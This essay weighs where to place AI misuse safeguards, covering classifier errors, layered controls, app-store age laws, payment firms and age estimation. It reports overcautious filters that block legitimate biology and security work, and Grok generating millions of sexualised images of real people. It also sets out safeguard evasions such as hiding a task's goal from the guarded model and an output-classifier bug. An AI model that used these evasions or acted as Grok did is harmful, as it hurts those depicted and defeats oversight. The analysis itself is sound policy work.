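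These numbers are tolerable if a block only sends the user to a weaker model, but a host that banned people after a single flag would ban mostly innocent users. Waiting for repeated flags before banning anyone helps. If false flags fell at random, an innocent user who sent 100 requests would have about a 5% chance of getting at least one, but only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of getting three.

False flags tend to fall repeatedly on the same people, however. An immunologist who triggers a biology filter on Monday will probably trigger it again on Tuesday, for the same reason. A low average rate of false flags over all traffic can hide a very high rate for one profession, and repeated flags may reflect only a person's job. The Forum's case for human reviewers applies here because they handle ambiguous material better, although they are slow and have to read people's conversations.

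Anthropic has at times accepted such errors on purpose. It sets its filters with a "safety margin" that also blocks requests that are probably harmless. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because otherwise it would have had to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that several weeks of rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier cut biology-related fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead, by about 85%. People asking about their lab results benefited most. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research.

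### Layering controls, and what they have in common

Since every control lets something through, one answer is to put safeguards in all four places. Suppose the safeguards on the weights, the service, the platform and the user each stop 90% of attempts at some harm. If their failures are independent, an attempt gets past all four with probability 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. This is a strong argument against relying on one safeguard, because none of the four has to be especially good.

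But suppose that 5% of attackers share a method that defeats every control, such as using the stolen account of a vetted researcher. That account comes with the full model and relaxed filters, it has already passed the identity check, and the payment firm sees an ordinary subscription. Tested alone, each control can still fail 10% of the time, because it misses those five attackers in every hundred plus five of the other 95. Together, the four fail about 5% of the time, or 500 times as often as the multiplication suggested. Adding a fifth control that the same method defeats would barely lower that rate.

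Sharma and colleagues tested layered safeguards by running a sample of their attackers' prompts on versions of the model with increasing protection. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training and about 14% of the time after refusal training. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Refusal training contributed little, probably because many attackers had reworded their questions to look innocent. The study also found a shared weakness unrelated to the classifiers. A programming error let the model send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and for a while this looked like a universal jailbreak.

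Designers can make layers of safeguards less likely to share the same mistakes by giving each layer different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that two text classifiers tended to make similar mistakes, while a probe on the model's activations made somewhat different ones. A probe combined with one small classifier caught more attacks than two text classifiers together and used less compute.

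The same reasoning favours spreading controls over the four places, because a payment record or a verified employer is a different kind of evidence from the words of a request. But the spread won't help against a person who switches to an open-weight model, because that one step avoids both the host's filter and its identity check.

False alarms also add up across layers. If four controls can each block a request and each wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless ones, together they may wrongly block nearly 0.2%. Running classifiers in sequence can avoid this, because the second reviews only what the first has flagged. But an attack that the first classifier misses never reaches the second, so Cunningham and colleagues send far more traffic to their second stage than they expect to block.

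### Judging purpose from text

Critics of filters object that the reason for a request is seldom clear from the request itself. Anthropic largely agrees in the case of hacking. People hired to test companies' defences routinely break into systems and develop exploits. Whether such work is legitimate depends on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", and a classifier that reads text can check neither.

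Anthropic sorts requests by whether they usually help attackers or defenders. Its rules for Fable 5 prohibit activities such as writing ransomware, which help attackers far more than defenders. They also block "high-risk dual use", including exploit development, until the company has better ways to limit it to known good actors. "Low-risk dual use" includes finding flaws that other available models can already find. Anthropic means to allow much of this but blocks a large fraction as part of the safety margin. The rules are meant to allow plainly defensive work, such as fixing known flaws. Fable 5.1 also lets users search for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have. It still blocks searching for them in compiled programs, because attackers more often have only those.

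This is a sensible way to guess, but it doesn't help the defender in the attack-code example, who wants a working exploit to test their own server. The filter blocks both the defender and the criminal. An attacker can also hide the purpose, as Trajectory Labs did, by never mentioning the target or the overall goal to the guarded model. Classifiers that follow a user across conversations, which OpenAI has begun to use for high-risk accounts, might catch more of these attempts, but they still couldn't confirm that the defender owns the server.

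### Models that nobody filters

The other main objection is that a host's safeguards protect only the models it hosts. Even for those models, protection can depend on which service a person uses. In Anthropic's tests of long conversations about child safety, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 84% of the time when used directly through the programming interface, and 100% of the time with the instructions that Claude.ai places before every conversation. A company that builds a companion chatbot through the programming interface writes its own instructions, so the 14-year-old's protection depends partly on how well the company writes them.

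People can run open-weight models without a host's permission, and so without its filters. The usual reply is that filters on hosted models still cover the abilities that matter most, because the most capable models are hosted. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

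On those figures, a filter on a leading model keeps a new hacking skill out of general use for perhaps half a year. That delay can be worth a lot if defenders use the full model during it to find and repair flaws. After that, the filter does much less good. Anthropic's rules already treat finding a flaw as less risky once other models can find it too.

A person who wants an unguarded model still has to find one, download it and get access to a computer powerful enough to run it. Search engines, model hosts and firms that rent out computers can make those steps harder.

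## Placing duties on app stores, model hosts, search engines and payment firms

Placing duties on platforms is attractive mainly because there are few of them and many services depend on each one. In July 2025, for example, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, looked at 85 websites that offered tools for undressing people in photographs. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or related services to 62 of the sites, and 54 let people sign in with a Google account. Closing anonymous websites one by one is slow, and their owners can reopen under new names. The three large companies are easy to identify and could have made business difficult for most of the sites.

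A platform can also act without the service's cooperation and without knowing which model the service runs. For example, an app store can remove an undressing app whether the app uses a hosted model or an open-weight one with no filter.

### Defences where the harm happens

The 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a more general reason to look beyond the model. Their example is a phishing email, which tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text may read like ordinary marketing, and the danger comes from the link, which the model may never receive. An email provider can check the link, so it has a better chance of stopping the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model.

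DNA synthesis screening applies the same idea to biological weapons. Laboratories usually order long stretches of DNA from companies that make them. A company that screens its orders checks who the customer is and uses software to compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If something matches, a biologist reviews the order and may ask what it is for, and the company can refuse to fill it. The check works the same way whether the customer had help from a hosted model, an altered open-weight model or a textbook. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering a model's training data lost much of its benefit when the model was given the missing text, but a customer given the same text would still need the physical DNA.

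Existing screening has gaps, though. In an exercise made public by Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT in 2024, 36 of 38 companies shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI protein-design software could also rewrite toxins so that screening tools no longer detected them reliably. After an update, the tools caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The update required no change to the design software, some of which anyone can download.

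The approach needs a later step that the wrongdoer can't avoid. For a biological weapon, that step may be ordering the DNA. The criminal with attack code needs only a vulnerable server, so the remaining defence is for the server's owner to fix the flaw. With the companion chatbot, the harm happens in the conversation itself, so there is no later step to guard. A platform can still help by telling the chatbot's developer that the user is 14.

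### Age signals from devices and app stores

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, or AB 1043, gives this job mainly to the makers of operating systems, such as Apple and Google. As of late November 2026, the law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* (Alajaji, 2026), an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes the law. *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), an analysis of a follow-up bill, explains how the original law works.

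Suppose a parent buys a 14-year-old a phone. During account setup, the operating system has to ask for the child's birth date or age, which the parent enters without showing a document. The operating system then assigns the child to one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. When the teenager downloads and opens a companion chatbot, the chatbot's developer has to request the bracket, and the operating system or app store sends it without a name or birth date. The developer may not share the bracket with third parties unless the law requires it.

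From then on, the law treats the developer as knowing that this user is between 13 and 15. The developer has to rely on the signal unless it has clear and convincing information of its own that the signal is wrong. The signal doesn't block anything by itself, but it can trigger some laws that protect children only when a company knows it is dealing with one. For example, California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

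California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child for negligent violations and $7,500 for intentional ones. An operating system maker or app store that tries in good faith to comply isn't liable if the signal is wrong or if a developer misuses it. Most of the legal risk therefore falls on developers.

The system depends on what somebody types at setup. The committee's analysis concedes that a minor can easily lie when a website asks for a birth date, and a teenager who sets up their own phone could lie in the same way. The signal also goes only to apps, so the developer gets none if the 14-year-old uses the chatbot's website instead. The follow-up bill, AB 1856, would have made browsers pass the signal to websites that have to check ages, but the legislature dropped that plan in July 2026 (Alajaji, *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating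 Law*, 2026). The Assembly approved the Senate's changes in late August by 69 votes to none (California Legislature, *California Assembly Bill 1856*, 2026).

The Motion Picture Association wanted developers to have the simpler option of telling app stores not to let minors download their apps. The committee objected that any developer could then shut children out to avoid having to comply with children's laws. Its concern seems reasonable for a general-purpose AI assistant that teenagers use for homework, but less so for an app that offers romantic partners.

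Texas, Utah, Louisiana and Alabama have passed laws that generally require app stores to verify the account holder's age, obtain a parent's consent for minors, and send the age band and the consent to the developer, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparing Enacted App Store Accountability Acts*. In Texas the store must use a "commercially reasonable" verification method, and a minor needs a parent's permission to download an app or buy something in it. The developer assigns the app an age rating and must give notice before significant changes so that the parent can reconsider. A developer that gets the rating wrong isn't liable if it applied widely adopted industry standards consistently and in good faith.

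Unlike California's law, the Texas law lets a parent decide whether to allow a companion chatbot before the child opens it. But it also requires adults who open a new account to prove their age, even if they only want a weather app.

That burden on adults was central to the court case. In December 2025, days before the Texas law was due to take effect, a federal judge blocked it, comparing it to making every bookshop check customers' ages at the door (Frankfurt Kurnit, *Texas App Store Accountability Act ENJOINED*). In June 2026 a federal appeals court let Texas enforce the law while the appeal continued. In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas versus Ken Paxton* (2026), the Fifth Circuit reasoned that an app listing proposes a commercial transaction even when the app is free, because users give their data in exchange. US courts allow states more room to regulate commercial speech than other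 speech, so on this view Texas needs only a reasonable fit between the law and its aim of protecting children.

The order predicts that Texas will probably win, but it doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional. On 6 July the Supreme Court refused to overturn the order and gave no reasons (US Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026). The appeals court heard the main arguments on 4 August. The judges debated whether an app store is more like a bookshop or a shopping mall, and seemed to be considering sending the case back to the lower court, according to Swift's *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law* (2026). The think tank ITIF objects in its *Amicus Brief to the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026) that Texas has turned private companies into government-mandated gatekeepers of lawful speech.

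Other states are further behind. A technology trade group dropped its challenge to Utah's law in April 2026, after the legislature delayed the main duties until 6 May 2027. McDermott's *Effort to invalidate original Utah App Store Act voluntarily dismissed* notes that private lawsuits will enforce the law, so companies may have to wait for a suit before they can contest it. Alabama's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Louisiana has amended its own, according to *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026).

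### Meta against Apple and Google

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has called for app-store duties since 2023. It argues that parents should be able to approve their children's apps in one place, instead of learning each app's controls, and that phones and app stores often already hold a birth date. The California committee's analysis lends this some support by warning that people who verify their age with a document may have to send it to dozens of services. Meta would also save money if someone else checked ages. It would still have some responsibility, because under a law like California's it could no longer claim that it didn't know a user was a child.

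Apple argued in a February 2025 paper, *Helping Protect Kids Online*, that most apps don't need to know anyone's age, so requiring every store customer to prove theirs would make millions of people hand over sensitive information for the sake of a small number of apps. Apple prefers to let parents share an age range with apps they choose, while services with adult content do their own checks. In March 2025, Google criticised Utah's plan because it would send children's age information to developers who had no use for it. Google proposed sending age signals only to apps that may pose a risk to minors.

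Each company's position leaves more of the work to the others, but that doesn't make any of the positions wrong. California's law was easier for the industry to accept. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* calls it "Big Tech-supported". The law doesn't require app stores to inspect documents or developers to establish ages themselves.

### Search results and unprotected sites

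Search engines influence which services people find, even though they don't run them. Since July 2025 the UK has required sites that carry pornography to use effective age checks to keep children out. *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), by Ofcom, the regulator that enforces this rule, tested what someone who wasn't logged in would find when searching for pornography. In May 2026, 33% of first-page Google results for general queries led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked UK visitors. In a similar test in June, the figure for Bing was 54%. Ofcom warns against comparing the two figures, because the methods differed and the analysis is at an early stage.

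At least one unprotected site appeared in 90% of the general searches on Google and 98% of those on Bing. This result may matter more, because a determined child needs only one such site. Searches that also asked for a way around age checks returned fewer unprotected sites (15% of first-page results on Google and 39% on Bing), possibly because they also return news stories and advertisements for VPNs.

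Ofcom also tracked the devices of a panel of children aged 8 to 14. Of those who visited pornography sites, 62% came directly from a search engine at least once. One 14-year-old boy spent 25 minutes moving between Google and 15 sites, often staying less than a minute on each, and ended on a page with no age check. Removing sites without age checks from the results would have made his search harder, but it would not affect most visits, because only about 30% came from search engines.

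UK law requires search engines to minimise children's exposure to pornography but doesn't make them check ages. Google and Bing give stricter settings to users they infer to be children, and have agreed to work with Ofcom on making unprotected sites harder to find. Demoting harmful results can have a large effect. In July 2024 Google said that changes to its ranking had cut exposure to explicit images by over 70% on searches for fake sexual images of named people.

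### Visa, Mastercard and MindGeek

Payment firms can cut off much of a website's income. In December 2020 the *New York Times* published allegations that Pornhub hosted videos of people who had not consented. That same month, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments for Pornhub's owner, MindGeek. Pornhub responded by removing videos from unverified uploaders, and within a week its library shrank from about 13.8 million videos to 2.9 million.

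In *Asymmetric content moderation in search markets*, Madio, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) compared daily traffic to 48 adult sites in eight countries with traffic to about 300 sites of other kinds, such as news and social media, to find out where the users went. MindGeek's sites lost 37% to 51% of their visits, depending on the statistical model, while rivals gained about 1.3% to 1.4% a week. More of the traffic to adult sites came through search engines and aggregators, which collect links to videos elsewhere, so those platforms helped people get around what the payment firms had done.

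Madio and colleagues conclude that much of the lost traffic went to barely regulated sites, many of them malicious or full of pirated videos. But by their own figures, these fringe sites gained about 6 to 7 million daily visits over six months, while MindGeek's large mainstream rivals gained 27 to 43 million. The rivals had kept their unverified videos, so users who switched to them were still moving to sites with weaker controls. Together, these gains exceed the 25 to 28 million daily visits that MindGeek lost, so some must have had another cause or come from people who now visited several sites instead of one.

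The payment firms changed what the largest company in the market hosted. Pornhub still had only 3.3 million videos in June 2021. But the firms had acted against only one company, so its users had plenty of alternatives. In October 2021 Mastercard began requiring banks that serve adult sites to make sure the sites verify the people who upload and appear in videos. A rule like this leaves users fewer alternatives, although it has little effect on free sites funded by advertising.

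The same power can harm lawful businesses. In July 2025 itch.io, an online games store, hid all its adult games from search after pressure from payment firms, including games that broke no law. *The New Gatekeepers* warned of this kind of unaccountable authority. A game maker has little recourse when a card company finds a category of business too risky, whereas it can appeal against a court order.

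### Filters at home, at school and on the network

Parents, schools and internet providers can block websites on a device or a whole network. Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash of the Oxford Internet Institute tested how well this works in a 2018 paper, *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material*. They used surveys from the European Union and Britain to compare parents' answers about using filters with what their children said they had recently seen online. The link between filter use and what children saw was inconsistent and too small to matter in practice. They estimated that 17 to 77 households would have to use a filter to keep one young person from seeing sexual material.

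The surveys may understate what filters do. Some parents probably install a filter because their child has already gone looking for pornography, which would make filtered homes look worse. And a child who sees one image instead of a hundred still counts as exposed. But newer research isn't much more favorable to filters. A review of parental controls by Mariya Stoilova, Monica Bulger and Sonia Livingstone, published in the *Journal of Children and Media*, found benefits in some studies, no effect in others, and harm to family relationships in a few.

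Network filters work especially poorly on chatbots. Because websites encrypt their traffic, a filter can usually detect which site a person visits but not what they write there. It can block a companion chatbot's website, but on a general assistant it can't distinguish a homework question from a romantic conversation. It also stops working when a phone switches to mobile data. In January 2023 New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks and devices. Pupils could still use it at home, and the schools lifted the block four months later.

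### Undressing tools and the Grok episode

Model hosts sometimes have better evidence of harm than other platforms. People who want an image model to draw a particular person often train a small add-on file on photographs of that person and upload it for others to use. The file's name or sample images may show who it depicts. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, published in 2025, Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford counted nearly 35,000 publicly downloadable model variants of this kind. People had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times, and 96% of the variants targeted women. Making one could take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on an ordinary computer.

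Most of these files were on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. In May 2025, under pressure from payment firms, Civitai banned models made to depict real people. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had copied more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face. The payment firms had changed a model host's rules, but people who had already saved the files could upload them to sites that had looser rules or didn't check uploads.

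App stores have had trouble enforcing their existing rules. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store that could undress people in photographs. It put their combined downloads at over 700 million, though many users may have wanted an ordinary photo editor or face-swapping app. Apple removed 28 of the apps after the group contacted it, and Google suspended some as well. Both stores review apps before listing them, but a developer may describe an app that can undress people as a harmless image tool, so a reviewer has to test it with a suitable photograph to find out.

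A much larger case involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs that other people had posted, and it published the results as replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

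One company controlled the model, the service and the social network, so the app stores were the only independent firms between the tool and its victims. On 9 January 2026 three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok. Neither company did so that month. Removing an obscure undressing app from a store affects few other people, but removing X would have affected hundreds of millions, most of whom had never made such an image. The stores also could not remove only the image editor.

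Indonesia and Malaysia blocked access to Grok that weekend and restored it within about a month, after X promised stronger safeguards. X first limited image editing on the social network to paying subscribers. On 14 January it said it would stop Grok's account there from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It kept all other image editing there limited to subscribers, arguing that this would help hold people who abused the feature accountable.

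## Checking who the user is

When X limited Grok's image editing to paying subscribers, it used a weak identity check, because a payment card can usually be traced to a person. A stronger check can also provide facts that a request leaves out, such as whether someone asking for attack code works in security or whether someone flirting with a chatbot is 14.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may want to repair the flaws or exploit them, and services that can't tell which have often refused. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user and their level of access as well as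 on the model. If so, a company can relax its filters for some users and keep them strict for everyone else.

### Trusted access for security work

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex was its most capable model for hacking. Individuals could prove who they were with a photo of a government ID. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that a verification company, Persona, processed these photos. The service then blocked fewer of their security requests, though classifiers still checked for suspicious activity. Teams that needed more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only programme.

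In April OpenAI added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, and said it was expanding access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer requests and to look for flaws in compiled programs. Anthropic's filters block that task on Fable 5.1. Anthropic was more selective with its strongest hacking model, Mythos Preview, which only about 40 organisations were getting at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

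OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and divides it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on several general models for defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained for hacking, for jobs such as authorised break-in tests and exploit development. Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI's newest general models keep their standard safeguards for Blue members, so these members have to choose between the best model and fewer refusals.

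To join Blue, an individual must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. The applicant first switches on Advanced Account Security, a setting that disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message. They register at least two other ways to sign in, including a physical security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy to another device. They save recovery keys, sign in again, and then go through the identity check. After choosing the key they will use for Daybreak, they wait for OpenAI's decision, which also depends on the intended use. In OpenAI's coding app, an approved member still gets the usual refusals until they switch Daybreak on.

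Published accounts of the key rule give different dates because OpenAI changed it. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (April 2026) required the setting from 1 June for individuals using the most permissive models, but let them use a passkey stored in software. In July, Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that a hardware-backed key would become compulsory on 1 September. OpenAI's help page still gave that date in August, but now gives existing individual members until 1 October 2026. Organisations follow separate rules.

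The tiers differ greatly in what they unlock. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of advanced hacking requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them, and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%.

Blue may help a good deal with everyday defensive work, which this test didn't measure, but it does almost nothing for a lone defender who wants a working exploit to try on their own server. To get that help, the defender has to belong to an organisation with Red approval. Red members now meet almost no refusals on this kind of task, so protection against misuse depends mainly on whom OpenAI admits and what misuse it detects afterwards.

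OpenAI therefore wants to see what members do. It warned in April that it might restrict access to permissive models under zero data retention, a setting in which it doesn't store a customer's conversations. It gave the same warning about access through other companies' platforms, where it may know less about the user. GPT-6 Cyber, a newer specialised model, requires further approval, and organisations can send it requests only from approved network addresses.

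Members may test only systems that they own or have permission to test. A passport doesn't show whether a member meets this condition, so OpenAI has to rely largely on the member's word. The original request was missing the same information.

Vetting can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, withdrew Blue access from the people affected and told them to reapply. Its support staff can't overturn a failed check or explain the result, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. A company that approves applications at its own discretion also can't entirely avoid "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, which Fouad Matin, a security researcher at OpenAI, told reporters in April nobody should do.

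### Vetting laboratories

OpenAI's biology programme admits only organisations. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants have to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research has to fit the institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public-health work and supervised teaching. Members get OpenAI's general models, while GPT-Rosalind, a more capable model for the life sciences, requires a separate application.

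The organisation must also help police misuse. It needs a way for staff to report misconduct, controls against abuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees access. It must notify OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, and it agrees to cover certain costs if use that breaks the terms leads to claims against OpenAI.

A laboratory knows its staff far better than OpenAI could from their passports, and it can see what they do at the bench. This makes it closer to Kraakman's chaperone than a check at sign-up is. But a competent biologist without an institution cannot get access. Excluding people without an institution seems easier to defend in biology than in security, where a skilled individual can do useful work with a laptop.

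### Anthropic's identity checks

Anthropic has asked some Claude users for identity documents since April 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* lists the triggers in broad terms. A user may be asked when opening certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. A Claude user may therefore be checked without having asked for anything new, unlike OpenAI's security members, who volunteer for a check to gain something.

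The user needs an original government photo ID, such as a passport, driving licence or national identity card. Anthropic refuses scans, photocopies, mobile driving licences, student cards and temporary paper documents. Persona, which also handles these checks, may ask for a live selfie. Anyone who runs out of attempts can ask Anthropic to review the case.

Even after a user passes an identity check, Anthropic may ban them for repeatedly breaking its rules, opening the account in an unsupported country, or being under 18. The same identity document can therefore help enforce regional and age restrictions as well as stop abuse.

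### How a service establishes age

Ofcom lists seven methods of establishing age that it considers capable of being "highly effective", the standard that UK law sets for pornography sites.

Photo-identification matching compares a document with a picture of the person presenting it. A digital identity service can establish someone's age and then confirm it to other businesses. With open banking, the user lets a bank confirm that they are an adult. The trade publication Biometric Update describes three other methods that use existing records. People in the UK must be 18 to have a credit card, so a valid card is evidence of age. Mobile networks restrict adult websites, and if a phone no longer has that restriction, its registered user is probably over 18. Email-based estimation checks where else someone has used the same address. An address that someone has used for household bills for years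 is unlikely to belong to a child.

These records describe the holder of the card, phone contract or email address, who may not be the person using the device. A 14-year-old with a parent's old phone could pass the network check without trying to deceive anyone.

The seventh method, facial age estimation, uses software to estimate a user's age from a picture of their face, without identifying them. The 32 services in Ofcom's sample offered this method most often, followed by photo-identification matching. Together, they completed over 69 million age checks in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months.

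On average, those services found 57.8% of the people who completed a check to be old enough. The rest included some adults, because many services require a face to look several years older than 18. Adults who fail the first check may pass another, and Ofcom couldn't tell how many did.

A face check also needs a liveness test, which looks for signs that a real person is in front of the camera. Without one, a child may pass by holding up a photograph of an adult. Two of the four dating services in the sample had no such test when Ofcom collected its data. All four have since begun to improve their checks.

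### Setting a challenge age

The age limit plus these extra years is called the challenge age. In its account of Ofcom's advice, the law firm Wiggin compares this to British shops asking anyone who looks under 25 to prove they are 18. On a website, people whose estimated age is below the challenge age go on to a second check, usually with a document.

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining facial age estimation*, cites an average error of 3.08 years in tests by NIST, the US standards agency. Suppose that the errors follow a bell curve centred on each person's true age. An average error of 3.08 years then implies a standard deviation, σ, of 3.08 × √(π/2), or about 3.86 years. If the service sets the pass mark at *T*, the share of people of true age *a* who pass is

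1 − Φ((*T* − *a*)/σ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. For a 17-year-old and a pass mark of 25, the gap of eight years is 2.07 standard deviations, and about 1.9% pass.

| Pass mark | 14-year-olds wrongly admitted | 17-year-olds wrongly admitted | 20-year-olds sent to a second check | 30-year-olds sent to a second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 15% | 40% | 30% | 0.1% |
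| 21 | 3.5% | 15% | 60% | 1% |
| 25 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 90% | 10% |

Raising the pass mark from 18 to 25 cuts the number of 17-year-olds wrongly admitted from about 400 in every 1,000 to 19, but about 900 of every 1,000 20-year-olds then need a second check, up from 300. Nearly all of the extra checks fall on young adults. If few children try to enter a service, the higher pass mark may inconvenience many adults for each child it stops, which is easier to justify for pornography than for a forum with occasional rude jokes.

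Real errors won't follow the curve exactly. They can differ between age groups and kinds of face, and some software has smaller errors than the example assumes. But the example suggests how much a service gives up by setting the pass mark at 18. Ofcom found that four of the five social media services that put adult content behind an active check used facial estimation with no challenge age. A second check also has to use different evidence. Some services in the sample offered people who failed only another try at the same method, which is little help to an adult who looks young.

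An age limit of 16 is harder to enforce because fewer teenagers have documents. The UK government plans to keep under-16s off certain social media services from spring 2027, and Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) considers how services could check users' ages. Ofcom accepts facial estimation, banking checks, digital identity and photo identification, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks*. Credit cards and mobile restrictions depend on being 18, so they can't help 16-year-olds prove their age.

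With the same error and the same seven-year margin, about 97% of 16-year-olds would fail the face check and need other proof. Ofcom expects that 16- and 17-year-olds without valid photo identification will probably need to do something about it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK social media ban* that many adults will also have to verify their age.

### Inferring age from behaviour

With age inference, the service guesses a user's age from activity it already records, so the user doesn't have to provide anything extra. Four of the nine social media services in Ofcom's sample used this method first, and asked for a face or document check only when the guess was uncertain or something else looked wrong.

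Ofcom has serious doubts about using a model to infer age from a user's activity. The model needs a period of activity before it can estimate age, and a child may see harmful material in the meantime. Ofcom wants services to apply protections until the model has classed a user as an adult, even if the user has declared an adult age.

Ofcom also tested the results indirectly by comparing the number of users the four services said they were protecting as children with its own estimates of how many children used each service. Some services' numbers were consistently lower than Ofcom's. Ofcom's estimates included people who browse without logging in, while the companies generally counted only accounts, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, Ofcom concluded that some services may have missed a significant proportion of their child users. It told services to replace inference or add another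 method unless they had reliable evidence that inference worked.

ChatGPT has inferred users' ages since January 2026. OpenAI said then that the model uses how long an account has existed, when and how its owner uses it, and the age the owner stated. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of the user's conversations. The prediction can change, and it can override the birth date a user gave at sign-up.

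If the system predicts that a user is under 18, ChatGPT switches the account to a version for teenagers, which reduces graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay, dangerous challenges, and content that promotes extreme dieting. The user can keep using this version without proving their age. To remove the restrictions, an adult can send Persona a live selfie or a government document, depending on the country. OpenAI receives a birth date or an age estimate, and Persona deletes the images within seven days.

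According to Sherwood News, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the system had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. At that rate, 120,000 of every million teenage users would get the adult version. This error rate compares quite well with that of the facial estimate in the example when the pass mark is 18, and OpenAI may have improved the system since. But the harm an error does depends on what the adult version contains. The figure comes from a report on OpenAI's plan for an "adult mode", which its own council of mental-health experts unanimously opposed. OpenAI postponed the feature, saying it wanted to concentrate on other products.

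The system also mistakes adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed in the teenage version and objected to providing a selfie or document to get out. OpenAI could catch more teenagers by treating more doubtful accounts as teenagers' accounts, but it would then misclassify more adults, just as a higher challenge age does.

### Chatbot laws in California and New York

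California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law and signed on 10 September 2026, lets companion chatbot operators skip age checks only if they give every user the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Many other state laws impose duties only when the operator knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor, which gives a company some reason not to find out.

When a 14-year-old downloads a companion app, the operator will mostly use the age bracket that the phone's operating system supplies. On a website, the operator has to make its own reasonable determination of the user's age. Draft rules from California's attorney general allow facial analysis, government documents and cryptographic proofs that reveal only whether someone is a minor, but not self-declaration. This is a little odd, because a birth date that someone types into a phone at setup can count as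 evidence but the same date typed into the chatbot's website can't.

An operator that allows children must assess the risks before releasing or substantially changing a chatbot, publish a child-safety policy and undergo independent audits. It must turn off the chatbot's lasting memory of conversations by default. If it finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. These duties replace SB 243's rules for minors, including reminders to take a break every three hours. Most take effect on 1 July 2027.

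An operator that identifies and excludes minors avoids most of these requirements. It only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so. That will probably be the cheapest choice for a romantic companion app. The operator of a homework assistant might prefer to apply the protections to everyone, since its adult users would lose less than a companion app's would. The law can also cover general assistants, because its definition includes any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, whatever its maker intended.

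If child protections apply to everyone, as with a safeguard in the weights, the operator doesn't need to know who anybody is, but adults get a product designed around children. An adult who values a companion's memory of earlier conversations may well prefer to show a document proving their age than lose that feature.

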